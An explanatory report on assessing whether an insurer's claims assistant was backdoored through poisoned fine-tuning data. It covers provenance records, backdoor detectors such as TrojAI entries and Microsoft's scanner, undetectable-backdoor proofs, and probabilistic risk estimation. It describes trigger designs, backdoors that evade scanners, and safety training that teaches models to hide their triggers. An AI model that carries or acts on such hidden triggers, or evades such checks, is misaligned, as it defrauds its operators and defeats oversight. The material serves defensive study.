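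One proposed defence is to calculate which preference pairs would affect training most if somebody had swapped their labels, then remove those pairs or give them less weight. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* shows that a developer can do this before training and without knowing what the attacker did. However, the developer also removes or down-weights unaltered data, so the model differs from one trained on the full clean set.

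### Why a small share is not reassuring

Suppose the insurer trained the assistant on 50,000 examples and the intruder altered 250 of them. The untouched 99.5 per cent should give the board little reassurance, because researchers have created working backdoors in fine-tuning with fewer than 250 examples. Spot checks would not help much either. If reviewers picked 100 examples at random, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the altered ones.

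The same mistake can affect the remedy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the altered examples, provided there are few of them. But in the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of the altered examples. In one series of tests with 1,500 altered examples, the planted behaviour peaked at between 42 and 62 per cent whatever the amount of clean data, up to 400,000 examples. When there were few altered examples, a very large surplus of clean data did weaken the effect. The insurer cannot know in advance whether dilution will work, so it would do better to find and remove the altered examples.

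These experiments help estimate how likely harm is if the intruder tampered with something, but they aren't evidence that the intruder did. Given their results, the insurer can't dismiss tampering just because it would have been small.

### What provenance records can settle

Provenance records let the insurer check which examples changed, which is much easier than judging which ones look malicious. The simplest record is a hash, the kind of stored digest that Hugging Face used to check its software. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash. If the insurer had hashed its examples before the intrusion, and that hash matched the hash of the file used for training, it could rule out tampering with that file.

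A single hash of a whole dataset shows only that something in it changed, while a separate hash of each example shows which examples changed. A signed file list contains the name and hash of every file and a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Comparing the files with the list reveals any that were edited, added or removed, and changing the list without the key invalidates the signature.

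The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. They also recommend keeping these records in a signed database that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer should abort training and audit the whole database.

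An organisation that did none of this can still use an offline copy. The insurer's engineers would match each example in the training file with its counterpart in the copy and sort the results into identical, edited, added and deleted. If 1,200 examples differ, reviewers can read those instead of all 50,000. If the intruder altered 250, about a fifth of the examples the reviewers read would be altered ones, compared with one in 200 if they read the whole file.

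Deleted examples deserve as much attention as the rest. An intruder could weaken the assistant by removing the examples that taught it to recognise one type of fraud, and a reviewer who read only the current file would see nothing wrong.

Reviewers should look for an independent reason for each difference, such as a written request for the change or the original claim file. An example's appearance is a poor guide, because subtle edits can seem valid to a human reader. The name of the account that made the change is also weak evidence, since the intruder may have been using an employee's credentials. If nobody can explain a difference, restoring the old version is the safe course.

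Kim and colleagues recommend random audits when there is too much data to review, because attackers can learn to avoid predictable checks. That is good advice for routine monitoring, but after a single intrusion the insurer has only 1,200 examples and can read them all.

If the insurer found tampering, it would still have to retrain the assistant after correcting the file, because the correction does not change what a model has already learned.

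### Where provenance records fail

A matching hash shows that data has not changed since it was hashed, but the data may already have been altered by then. If the intruder got in before the insurer made its offline copy, both versions could contain the same altered examples, and comparing them would show no difference. If the team finds that a key was stolen before the insurer made that copy, it will need an older one for the comparison.

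For data scraped from the web, there may be no trustworthy original to compare with. Some web datasets are lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired web address on the list can replace the content there. A hash made when the link was added would expose the change. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that when a developer collects pages by crawling the web, there is no original version to hash. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can get altered text into such collections through public discussion pages. The amount that ends up in the training data depends on how the developer crawls and filters, so it has to be measured.

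The insurer has this problem with the model it started from. It cannot inspect the pretraining data, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside data and models fully. The joint guidance advises customers to ask the model's developer to certify that the training data included nothing known to be compromised. This assurance is fairly weak because it doesn't cover undetected compromises. Still, the insurer took on this risk when it chose the model, and the intrusion has not increased it.

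Records are also of little use if the intruder could edit them. If the insurer stored its hashes with the examples, under the same permissions, the intruder could have replaced an example and its hash together. Signing prevents this only if the intruder could not reach the signing key, and even a large technology company can have its key stolen, as Microsoft did.

An intruder who can edit a training example may also be able to change its "last modified" date. The engineers should therefore select examples for review by comparing their contents with the offline copy, rather than by checking which dates fall within the 40 days. They should also confirm that the copy stayed offline for all 40 days. If an automatic backup connected to it during that time, the intruder may have been able to alter the copy too.

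## What tests of the finished model can show

If the insurer's records can't settle whether somebody altered the examples, its engineers can examine the assistant itself. They would normally start with an accuracy test, in which the assistant handles old claims that it has never seen and they compare its recommendations with the right answers. This can reveal crude damage and some kinds of bias, but it will almost certainly miss a backdoor, because the test claims almost never contain the trigger. If a phrase appears in a share q of ordinary claims, the chance that n test claims include it at least once is

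1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a trigger phrase appears in one claim in 100,000, a test on 2,000 claims has about a 2 per cent chance of including it. An intruder can bring that chance close to zero by choosing a phrase no honest customer would write. If the trigger did turn up once, the engineers would see a single wrong payment among the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this misses wrong answers on rare inputs. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, then sell applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the loan amount to get approved.

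Something other than an odd phrase can trigger a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites research in which a model turned harmful depending on the year stated in its instructions, and otherwise passed standard safety tests. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers made of short strings scattered across a conversation, and a backdoor that activates only when somebody fine-tunes the model again. Nobody can try every possible trigger, so researchers have developed tests for the traces that a backdoor leaves inside a model.

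### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

Much of the evidence on these tests comes from TrojAI, the US programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. It started in 2020 and ran a series of competitive rounds, each with its own type of model. Research teams built detectors, while NIST and other evaluators trained many models, some with backdoors and some without.

The evaluators published some of the models for practice and held back two other sets. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran on its own machines without an internet connection, so no team member could look at a test model or step in by hand. Because teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, they could gradually tune their detectors to the first held-back set. The evaluators used the second set to check for this tuning.

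The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table shows the range of AUCs across teams and rounds for the two main families of methods. Where a team tried several settings, the table uses its standard ones.

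| Models tested | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.99 (one round) | 0.61–0.93 |
| Object detection in images | 0.52–0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 0.95–0.97 (one round) | 0.75–0.95 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network traffic detection | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
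| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

A test's detection rate can't be read directly from its AUC, because it depends on the score someone chooses as the threshold for calling a model suspicious. A lower threshold catches more tampered models but raises more false alarms. If the scores of clean and tampered models followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 would allow a detection rate of about 63 per cent with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, or about 87 per cent with a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. An assessor who takes 0.92 to mean that the test finds 92 per cent of backdoors could be badly wrong.

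### Statistics of the model's weights

Planting a backdoor changes some of a model's weights, or parameters. In weight analysis, the tester takes a collection of similar models already known to be clean or tampered with and calculates summary figures for each layer, such as averages and extreme values. The tester uses these figures to train a much simpler model to tell clean models from tampered ones, then applies it to the same figures from the model being tested. This requires access to that model's weights. The result is a probability that the model was tampered with, but it doesn't identify the input that triggers the backdoor or explain the finding.

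The method is fast. In most rounds, one team's detector checked all the models in under an hour. But accuracy falls as models grow, because a large model has more room for many small changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation.

A detector can also fail when the models become more varied. One weight method scored 0.96 in an object detection round with two model designs and a single dataset, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, in a later object detection round with a wider mix. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that the teams needed significant work to move a method from one domain to another. Many detectors were also sensitive to details such as how long the developers had trained the model. A high score on models that detect malware is therefore very weak evidence that a method will work on a claims assistant.

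The insurer has the advantage of knowing which model it started from. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when a model had been fine-tuned from a known original, since the tester can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. The insurer can do this only if it holds the weights. If it fine-tuned the model through another company's online service, it probably does not.

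### Working backwards to a trigger

A tester can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. For an image model, the tester adds a small patch to clean pictures and adjusts it until the model changes its answer. If the same patch makes the model give the same answer for many different pictures, it may be a trigger. Text is harder to search because a word can't be adjusted gradually. Some TrojAI teams solved this by giving every word in the vocabulary a weight and adjusting the weights to identify likely trigger words.

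Searching for a backdoor's trigger usually requires the model's weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computing. One team reported that existing scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours for each object detection model, when the time limit was ten minutes. The search produces a candidate trigger that staff can try out, which is much better evidence than a suspicion score. It works less well if the trigger is large or subtle, or if several triggers produce the same response. An attacker who knows the method can also design a backdoor to defeat it.

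For large language models, the most successful team searched for the response instead of the trigger. When a model has learned to give one fixed response, each word of that response strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. The team's scanner, BAIT, tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether an unusually predictable sentence follows across many prompts. On 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. Three of the models were closed, and the team could reach them only through OpenAI's service. In TrojAI's 2024 language model round, BAIT and another team's method, which looked for unusually well-memorised text, both scored 1.00.

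These perfect scores came from a narrow test. Every trigger and response in the round was a fixed sequence of words, and the evaluators admitted a tampered model only if each trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When they later ran four of the perfect-scoring detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors are not always harder to find. But the insurer can't assume that its intruder wanted a reliable backdoor, because a fraud ring that submits many claims can make money even if the trigger works only some of the time.

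Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The detectors' AUC of 1.00 was for triggers that were fixed phrases. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

### Microsoft's scanner

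In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on three regularities that Microsoft observed in tampered models:

- A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much more predictable.
- Tampered models tend to memorise the altered training examples, and the right prompt can make them repeat fragments, sometimes including the trigger.
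- Part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often works too, so the tester doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce the other effects. It needs the weights but does no further training, which limits the compute required. The insurer could also compare the recited text with its offline copy. Any recited example missing from the copy would need explaining.

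Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, six models had backdoors that made them write insecure code in varying forms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of them.

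These are small samples. With 36 successes in 41, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 74 to 96 per cent. The false alarm rate is even less certain, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other types of backdoor. The insurer's backdoor might not produce a fixed response, because the assistant could recommend payment and explain each decision in different words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a test model of this general kind, which answers normally when the trigger appears but adds a fact about whales. The insurer can learn little from the 88 per cent figure about how often the scanner would catch a backdoor like that.

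### Probing internal activations

A linear probe is a simple test that separates two kinds of input by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Reese and colleagues describe using probes on 40 language models to separate inputs that set off a backdoor from those that don't. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993. The probes did better when the planted response came immediately after the trigger (0.998 on average) than when it could come anywhere later in the text (0.865).

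But the researchers built those probes using triggers they already knew, whereas the insurer doesn't know whether a trigger exists. More promisingly, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 without any information about the trigger. Such a probe still recognises a backdoor only when it activates, so the input has to contain the trigger. The probe would therefore be more useful to the insurer for monitoring live claims than for testing the assistant before release.

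A probe can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Probes designed to recognise the language still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French.

Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), such features separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Reese and colleagues had less success when they compared a tampered question-answering model with a clean one. The differences also appeared with harmless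 text, so they could not attribute any feature to the backdoor.

### Open-ended auditing

An auditor can also search without assuming any particular kind of backdoor. At the insurer, the auditor might change the dates, names and layout of claims, try unusual wording, and follow up anything strange. The auditor needs access to the assistant and plenty of time, and produces a list of suspicious behaviours with examples. An audit can find problems that no scanner was designed to detect, but it covers only what the auditor thinks of trying, and its detection rate is hard to measure because it depends so much on the auditor.

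Software can help auditors decide where to look for a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one method on a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a trigger built around the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor who counted only prompts that caused bad behaviour would have missed both backdoors.

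Training the model to stop bad behaviour that an audit finds can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In experiments by Anthropic that Reese and colleagues summarise, such training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The insurer should keep a copy of the assistant from before any such training, and test that copy.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody planted

A test for triggers can raise an alarm even when no intruder has tampered with the model. Models learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and some of these shortcuts behave like triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and report that false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

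One team reduced false alarms by comparing each suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes of image. If the trigger contained only features that normally distinguish one class from the other, the team treated it as natural. This improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent and another's by 25 per cent.

Suppose a scanner finds that the insurer's assistant nearly always recommends payment when a claim names a certain repair chain. The assistant may have learned this because the chain has sent in honest claims for years. The engineers can check whether the same pattern appears in the offline copy of the training data, and whether an assistant trained on that copy behaves the same way. If it does, the pattern probably predates the intrusion. The insurer would still have to fix it, since a fraudster who discovers the pattern can exploit it as easily as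 one an attacker planted.

### Removing a backdoor after finding it

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Repair methods can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be certain they have removed all of it. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the proportional fall in the backdoor's success rate by the share of general ability the model kept, so a perfect repair with no loss of ability would score 1. One method for image models scored 0.94, while the best entry in a published snapshot of the results for language models scored 0.52.

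Later methods do better on their own tests. Lin (2026) reports cutting the average success rate of backdoors in several language models to 4.41 per cent, while keeping performance within 0.5 per cent of the original. If that rate applied to the insurer's assistant, a fraudster who submitted 50 claims containing the trigger could still expect about two to succeed. Retraining avoids this problem if the training examples are clean.

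### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. They consider a classifier that answers either +1 or −1. An honest training procedure produces a classifier h. A dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key, and anyone holding the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

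The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h without the key.

How much tests can prove depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, an attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier. The tester cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Backdoors of this type can also survive further training. If the tester can see all the weights and the training data, it has been proved only for certain simple learning methods that an attacker can hide a backdoor. In that case, the attacker follows the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

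*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the second construction and notes that no statistical defence can detect the backdoor unless that hardness assumption is false.

The proofs concern classifiers and an attacker who controls the training, so they do not show that the insurer's tests must fail. The insurer's engineers ran the training and, as far as is known, the intruder could only change training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably be detectable to a tester who can see the whole model. The proofs would matter more if the security team found that the intruder had also reached the training software. They also limit what the insurer can learn about the model it started from, which another company trained.

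### Using a test result in the assessment

The assessor should record each result as a detection rate for a named class of tampering, together with a false alarm rate. For example, the record might state that the scan finds about 88 per cent of fixed-response backdoors in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and that it found none in this one. This is much more useful to the risk owner than "the scan was clean", which gives them no basis for weighing the risk.

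Published detection rates need checking before anyone relies on them. For example, *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests its detector on 40 responses from one 8-billion-parameter model with one known trigger, so even a high detection rate would be evidence about only a single backdoor.

The insurer can measure the scan's detection and false alarm rates on its own assistant. Fine-tuning costs little enough that its engineers could train 40 trial versions from the offline copy, with a colleague planting backdoors in 20 of them. The people running the scan should not know which versions have backdoors. If the scan found 12 of the 20 backdoors and wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean versions, the detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 36 to 81 per cent, and the false alarm rate would be 5 per cent.

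These rates apply only to the kinds of backdoor the colleague planted. The assessor also has to allow for kinds that nobody tested, such as triggers scattered across several messages. If the assessor judges that these make up a quarter of the plausible tampering, and assumes the scan would find none of them, the overall detection rate falls to 45 per cent. The quarter is a judgement, so the assessor should state it and show how the detection rate changes if it is wrong.

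A clean assistant passes the scan 95 per cent of the time and a tampered one 55 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the assistant is clean, and should lower the estimated probability of tampering a little. A scan with a higher detection rate would justify a larger reduction. Some of the engineers may object that this scan is worthless because it misses more than half of all tampering, but that would be true only if it flagged clean models just as often as tampered ones.

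Passing a second scan may add less evidence than passing the first. Two scanners that both rely on fixed responses tend to miss the same backdoors, so the assessor can't multiply their miss rates. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains from combining did not always carry over to the second held-back set. The insurer should choose a second scanner that works on a different principle, and use the same 40 trial versions to see whether it catches any of the eight backdoors the first missed.

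## Estimating likelihood from incomplete evidence

Passing a scan lowers the estimated probability of tampering, but the insurer needs an estimate to start from. "How likely is this assistant to harm us?" is too broad to answer well, so the assessor can break it into smaller questions that evidence or experience can help answer.

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely an accident is. They trace the events that could lead to one, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems. In the paper's simplified example, harm requires that a system has a dangerous capability, somebody misuses it, and the misuse does damage. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

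### From write access to harm

For this intrusion to harm the insurer, the intruder must have had write access to the examples and altered some of them. The alteration must also have survived training as a working behaviour in the assistant, and something must activate that behaviour once the assistant is in use. The probability of harm is therefore

P(access) × P(tampering, given access) × P(survival, given tampering) × P(activation, given survival).

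The product of the probabilities can't be higher than the smallest one. If the insurer could show that the training run had read a file made before the intrusion, the intruder could not have tampered with it, and the remaining probabilities would no longer matter. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest looking for limiting steps like this, since strong evidence about one can cap the estimate for the whole chain.

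The insurer already knows from its system configuration that the intruder had write access, so the probability of access is 100 per cent.

Survival depends mostly on the intruder's skill. Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 altered refusals to create a backdoor that usually worked, so an intruder who understood fine-tuning would probably have succeeded, while one who changed a few payments at random probably would not have. The assessor might put the probability of survival at 50 to 100 per cent.

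The probability of activation is a forecast, so it needs a stated period, such as the first year of use. A fraud ring that had planted a backdoor would presumably try to use it, but the ring might have noticed that the insurer had revoked the stolen key and decided to stay away. The assessor might put the probability at 30 to 90 per cent, and should revise that range for any release that gives the assistant fewer claims to handle or less authority.

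Both of these ranges are judgements. So is the probability of tampering, which is the hardest of the four to estimate.

### Choosing a starting range for tampering

The best evidence would be a list of past intrusions in which someone gained write access to training data, showing how many led to tampering. The insurer has no such list, and the well-documented cases are too few and too different to estimate a rate from. For example, the intruder at Hugging Face modified a private source repository, while the group that broke into Microsoft's email service is known for reading messages.

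Published counts of data-poisoning attacks would probably be too low. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, consider cybersecurity one of the areas of AI risk best suited to numerical estimates, partly because organisations already identify and report many attacks. They are much less likely to identify and report poisoned data, because a company knows immediately when its files have been locked but may not notice a working backdoor.

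Motive helps a little in estimating whether the intruder altered the training examples. Someone who wanted customer records to sell would gain nothing by altering them and would run a greater risk of discovery, but someone planning insurance fraud could gain a lot. The intruder would also have had to recognise the files as training data and know roughly what to change. This suggests that most intruders would leave the examples alone, but it isn't enough to estimate a numerical probability.

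That leaves expert judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a formal procedure to question experts, because unaided judgement is prone to bias. For example, people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind. The insurer's security staff have spent months reading about Hugging Face, so they may think tampering is more common than it is.

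In the Delphi method, specialists give their estimates and reasons anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the others. Touzet and colleagues also recommend a varied panel and training in calibration. When experts are well calibrated, events they call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten. The insurer can test their calibration with questions whose answers it already knows.

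The wording of the question also matters. The assessor could ask, "Suppose 100 different intruders each had write access to these examples for up to 40 days. How many would alter at least one?" The panel should answer before hearing the results of the log search or the model scan. Otherwise, its members may lower their estimates because the logs looked clean, and the assessor will count the same evidence twice when updating those estimates.

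Suppose a forensic consultant on the panel answers 2 per cent, because nearly all the intruders she has dealt with wanted something to sell. A fraud investigator answers 20 per cent, because organised fraudsters would pay well for an assistant that approves their claims. The other answers fall in between and don't converge in further rounds, so the starting range is 2 to 20 per cent.

Wisakanto and colleagues instead have assessors compare the assumptions behind diverging estimates and, if differences remain, adopt the highest well-justified figure to avoid underestimating the risk. At the insurer, that would be 20 per cent. This is a reasonable safety margin, but a risk owner who saw only that figure would not know that another competent person had estimated 2 per cent. The insurer does better to carry both estimates through the calculation.

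### Links that share a cause

An assessor might ask one expert about tampering, another about survival and a third about activation, then multiply their answers. This can go badly wrong if the same cause affects all three. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to have been a skilled fraudster or an opportunist:

| | Skilled fraudster | Opportunist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampers with the examples | 20% | 2% | 11% |
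| Tampering survives training | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Backdoor activates in use | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| All three happen | 16.2% | 0.08% | 8.1% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 3.3 per cent, but the correct answer is 8.1 per cent. If somebody tampered with the examples, it was probably the skilled fraudster, whose tampering usually survives, so the probability of survival given tampering is about 84 per cent rather than 55. Multiplying the probabilities works only when each one takes the earlier steps into account.

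Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for this problem. These are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities. In the insurer's network, arrows would run from the intruder's skill to tampering, survival and activation, so everyone could see and question the assumption that skill affects all three. When nobody is sure of the causes, an assessor can use a copula, a function that describes how strongly several quantities vary together without explaining why. The insurer's problem is small enough for a table like the one above.

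Repeated attempts aren't independent either. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses 100 failed phishing attempts to design the 101st. Similarly, a fraudster whose first claim is refused may reword the next one. A calculation that assumes each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed will understate the chance that one eventually does.

### Updating after a clean log search

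The insurer's logs cover 26 of the 40 days, or 65 per cent of the period. Suppose the assessor judges that if the intruder altered examples on a logged day, there is a 90 per cent chance that the logs would show it and a reviewer would notice. The search's detection rate is then

d = 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585.

Let p be the probability of tampering before the search. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the intruder tampered and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there was no tampering, which has probability 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pd. (This assumes that reviewers never mistake an honest change for tampering.) The probability of tampering after a clean search is the share of clean results that hide tampering:

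p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If 1,000 insurers were in the same position and p were 20 per cent, intruders would have tampered with the examples at 200 of them. The log search would detect the tampering at 117 of these and miss it at 83. The other 800 insurers would also get clean results, so 83 of the 883 insurers with clean results, or 9.4 per cent, would have altered examples. With p at 2 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.8 per cent.

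A clean search therefore reduces the estimated probability of tampering from 2–20 per cent to 0.8–9.4 per cent. The probability would fall to zero if the search were certain to find any tampering (d = 1), and would stay at p if the search had no chance of finding it (d = 0).

Using the share of logged days as a probability assumes that the intruder was equally likely to act on any day and acted on only one. If the intruder altered examples on three random days, the chance that all three fell in the gap in the logs would be less than 4 per cent, so the search would be more informative than that share suggests. It would be less informative if the missing logs are from the first 14 days, because an intruder who altered the examples soon after arriving would have left no trace in the surviving logs.

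### Adding the model scan

The model scan can also raise false alarms, so the formula needs one more term. If f is the false alarm rate, the probability of tampering after a clean scan is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is now the probability after the log search and d is the scan's detection rate. The false alarm rate is 5 per cent. In the insurer's trial with planted backdoors, the detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If a quarter of plausible tampering is of kinds the scan can't find, the lower figure falls to 27 per cent. The assessor rounds these to a range of 30 to 80 per cent.

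The assessor gets the lowest defensible estimate by combining the lower probability with the better detection rate. A clean scan then reduces the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 per cent. The highest estimate combines the higher probability with the worse detection rate. In that case, of the 883 insurers with clean logs, about 58 with altered examples and 760 without would pass the scan, so the probability falls from 9.4 to 7.1 per cent. The insurer's estimate after both checks is therefore 0.2 to 7.1 per cent.

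Using the formula twice assumes that tampering missed by the log search is no harder for the scan to find than other tampering. That may be optimistic, because an intruder who knew how to avoid the logs might also know how to avoid a scanner. Using a low detection rate of 30 per cent for the upper end of the range partly allows for this.

These estimates also assume that the missing logs expired. If the team found that the intruder had deleted them, it could not trust the surviving logs either, and the assessor should set the log search's detection rate to 0. The upper estimate would then more than double to 15.6 per cent, and the lower would become 0.4 per cent. Even these figures may be too low, because the deletion would also give the panel reason to reconsider its starting range of 2 to 20 per cent.

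### Which inputs matter most

Much of the final range comes from judgement, even though it looks calculated. The last column shows how the upper figure of 7.1 per cent would change if only one input were different.

| Input | Value used | Basis | Upper figure with a different value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of tampering | 2–20% | Judgement | 3.3% if the top of the range were 10% |
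| Chance that tampering fell on a logged day | 65% | Count of days, plus an assumption about timing | 9.2% if it were 50% |
| Chance that the logs showed it and a reviewer noticed | 90% | Judgement | 10.1% if it were 60% |
| Scan detection rate | 30–80% | Trial, plus judgement about untested kinds | 2.1% if it were known to be 80% |
| Scan false alarm rate | 5% | Trial | 8.3% if it were 20% |

The starting probability contributes most to the width of the range. With the scan's detection rate fixed at 30 per cent, raising the starting probability from 2 to 20 per cent increases the result more than elevenfold, from 0.6 to 7.1 per cent. Varying the detection rate across its whole range, with the starting probability fixed at 20 per cent, only moves the result between 2.1 and 7.1 per cent.

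However, the biggest source of uncertainty may not be the easiest to reduce. The experts disagree about what the intruder wanted, and the insurer may never find out. But its engineers could measure the scan's detection rate more precisely just by training more trial versions. They could also test the 90 per cent figure by having a colleague alter some examples in a copy of the system and checking whether the reviewers notice.

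The assessor estimates the probability of harm by multiplying the probability of tampering, 0.2 to 7.1 per cent, by the ranges for survival and activation, which gives about 0.03 to 6.4 per cent. The lower figure is less than a sixth of its previous value, but the upper one has hardly changed, because a cautious assessor can't rule out a skilled intruder whose backdoor works and who means to use it. The insurer therefore uses the probability of tampering as its main figure and treats any tampering as if it had worked. This somewhat overstates the risk, but it avoids lowering the estimate based on guesses about the intruder's skill.

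### When a simulation narrows the range

The assessor could present the result as a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. The usual way to produce one is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose the assessor treats every starting probability from 2 to 20 per cent as equally likely, does the same for scan detection rates from 30 to 80 per cent, and assumes that the two are unrelated. The average result is 2.4 per cent, and nine in ten results fall between about 0.5 and 5.3 per cent. This range is narrower than 0.2 to 7.1 per cent because extreme values rarely coincide when the computer draws them separately, not because anyone has learned more about the intrusion. In reality, extreme values might well coincide, since a skilled fraudster is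 both more likely to tamper and better at evading the scan.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a narrow spread. The paper presents a system that scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities from 0 to 1. Each score combines ratings of likelihood and impact with five other factors, such as how strictly the system is regulated and how much risk remains after safeguards. For a general-purpose public chatbot, data poisoning scored 0.756, and the scores from 1,000 simulated runs had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 0.012. Someone who saw only those two numbers might think the risk was known very precisely.

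But the score isn't a probability. The likelihood rating reflects how often each type of incident appears in a public database, which lists 31 data poisoning incidents. The other factors add to the score no matter how unlikely the event is, so two vulnerabilities with a likelihood rating of zero still score 0.438.

The narrow spread also comes almost entirely from Muhammad and colleagues' assumptions about the inputs. They let likelihood and impact vary by up to 10 per cent in either direction, and gave the other five factors standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05. Combining these spreads with the weights in the scoring formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.011 without any simulation. Doubling the assumed spreads would roughly double the spread of the result. Running the simulation a million times would only estimate the effect of those assumptions more precisely.

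Muhammad and colleagues reasonably describe the standard deviation as a measure of how sensitive a score is to changes in its inputs, but it doesn't show whether those inputs were right. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about Monte Carlo simulation in general, listing "garbage in, garbage out" among its drawbacks.

### One number or a range

Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that ranks ways of reporting uncertain risks from least to most informative. The first five are naming the hazard, describing the worst case, setting plausible upper limits, giving a single best estimate, and drawing a single curve that shows the probability of each level of loss. The sixth is a family of curves, one for each expert or set of assumptions. A single curve mixes chance variation with missing knowledge, whereas the gaps between several curves show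 how much the experts' views or the data differ. The insurer's range is a simple version of a family of curves, with one calculation at each end.

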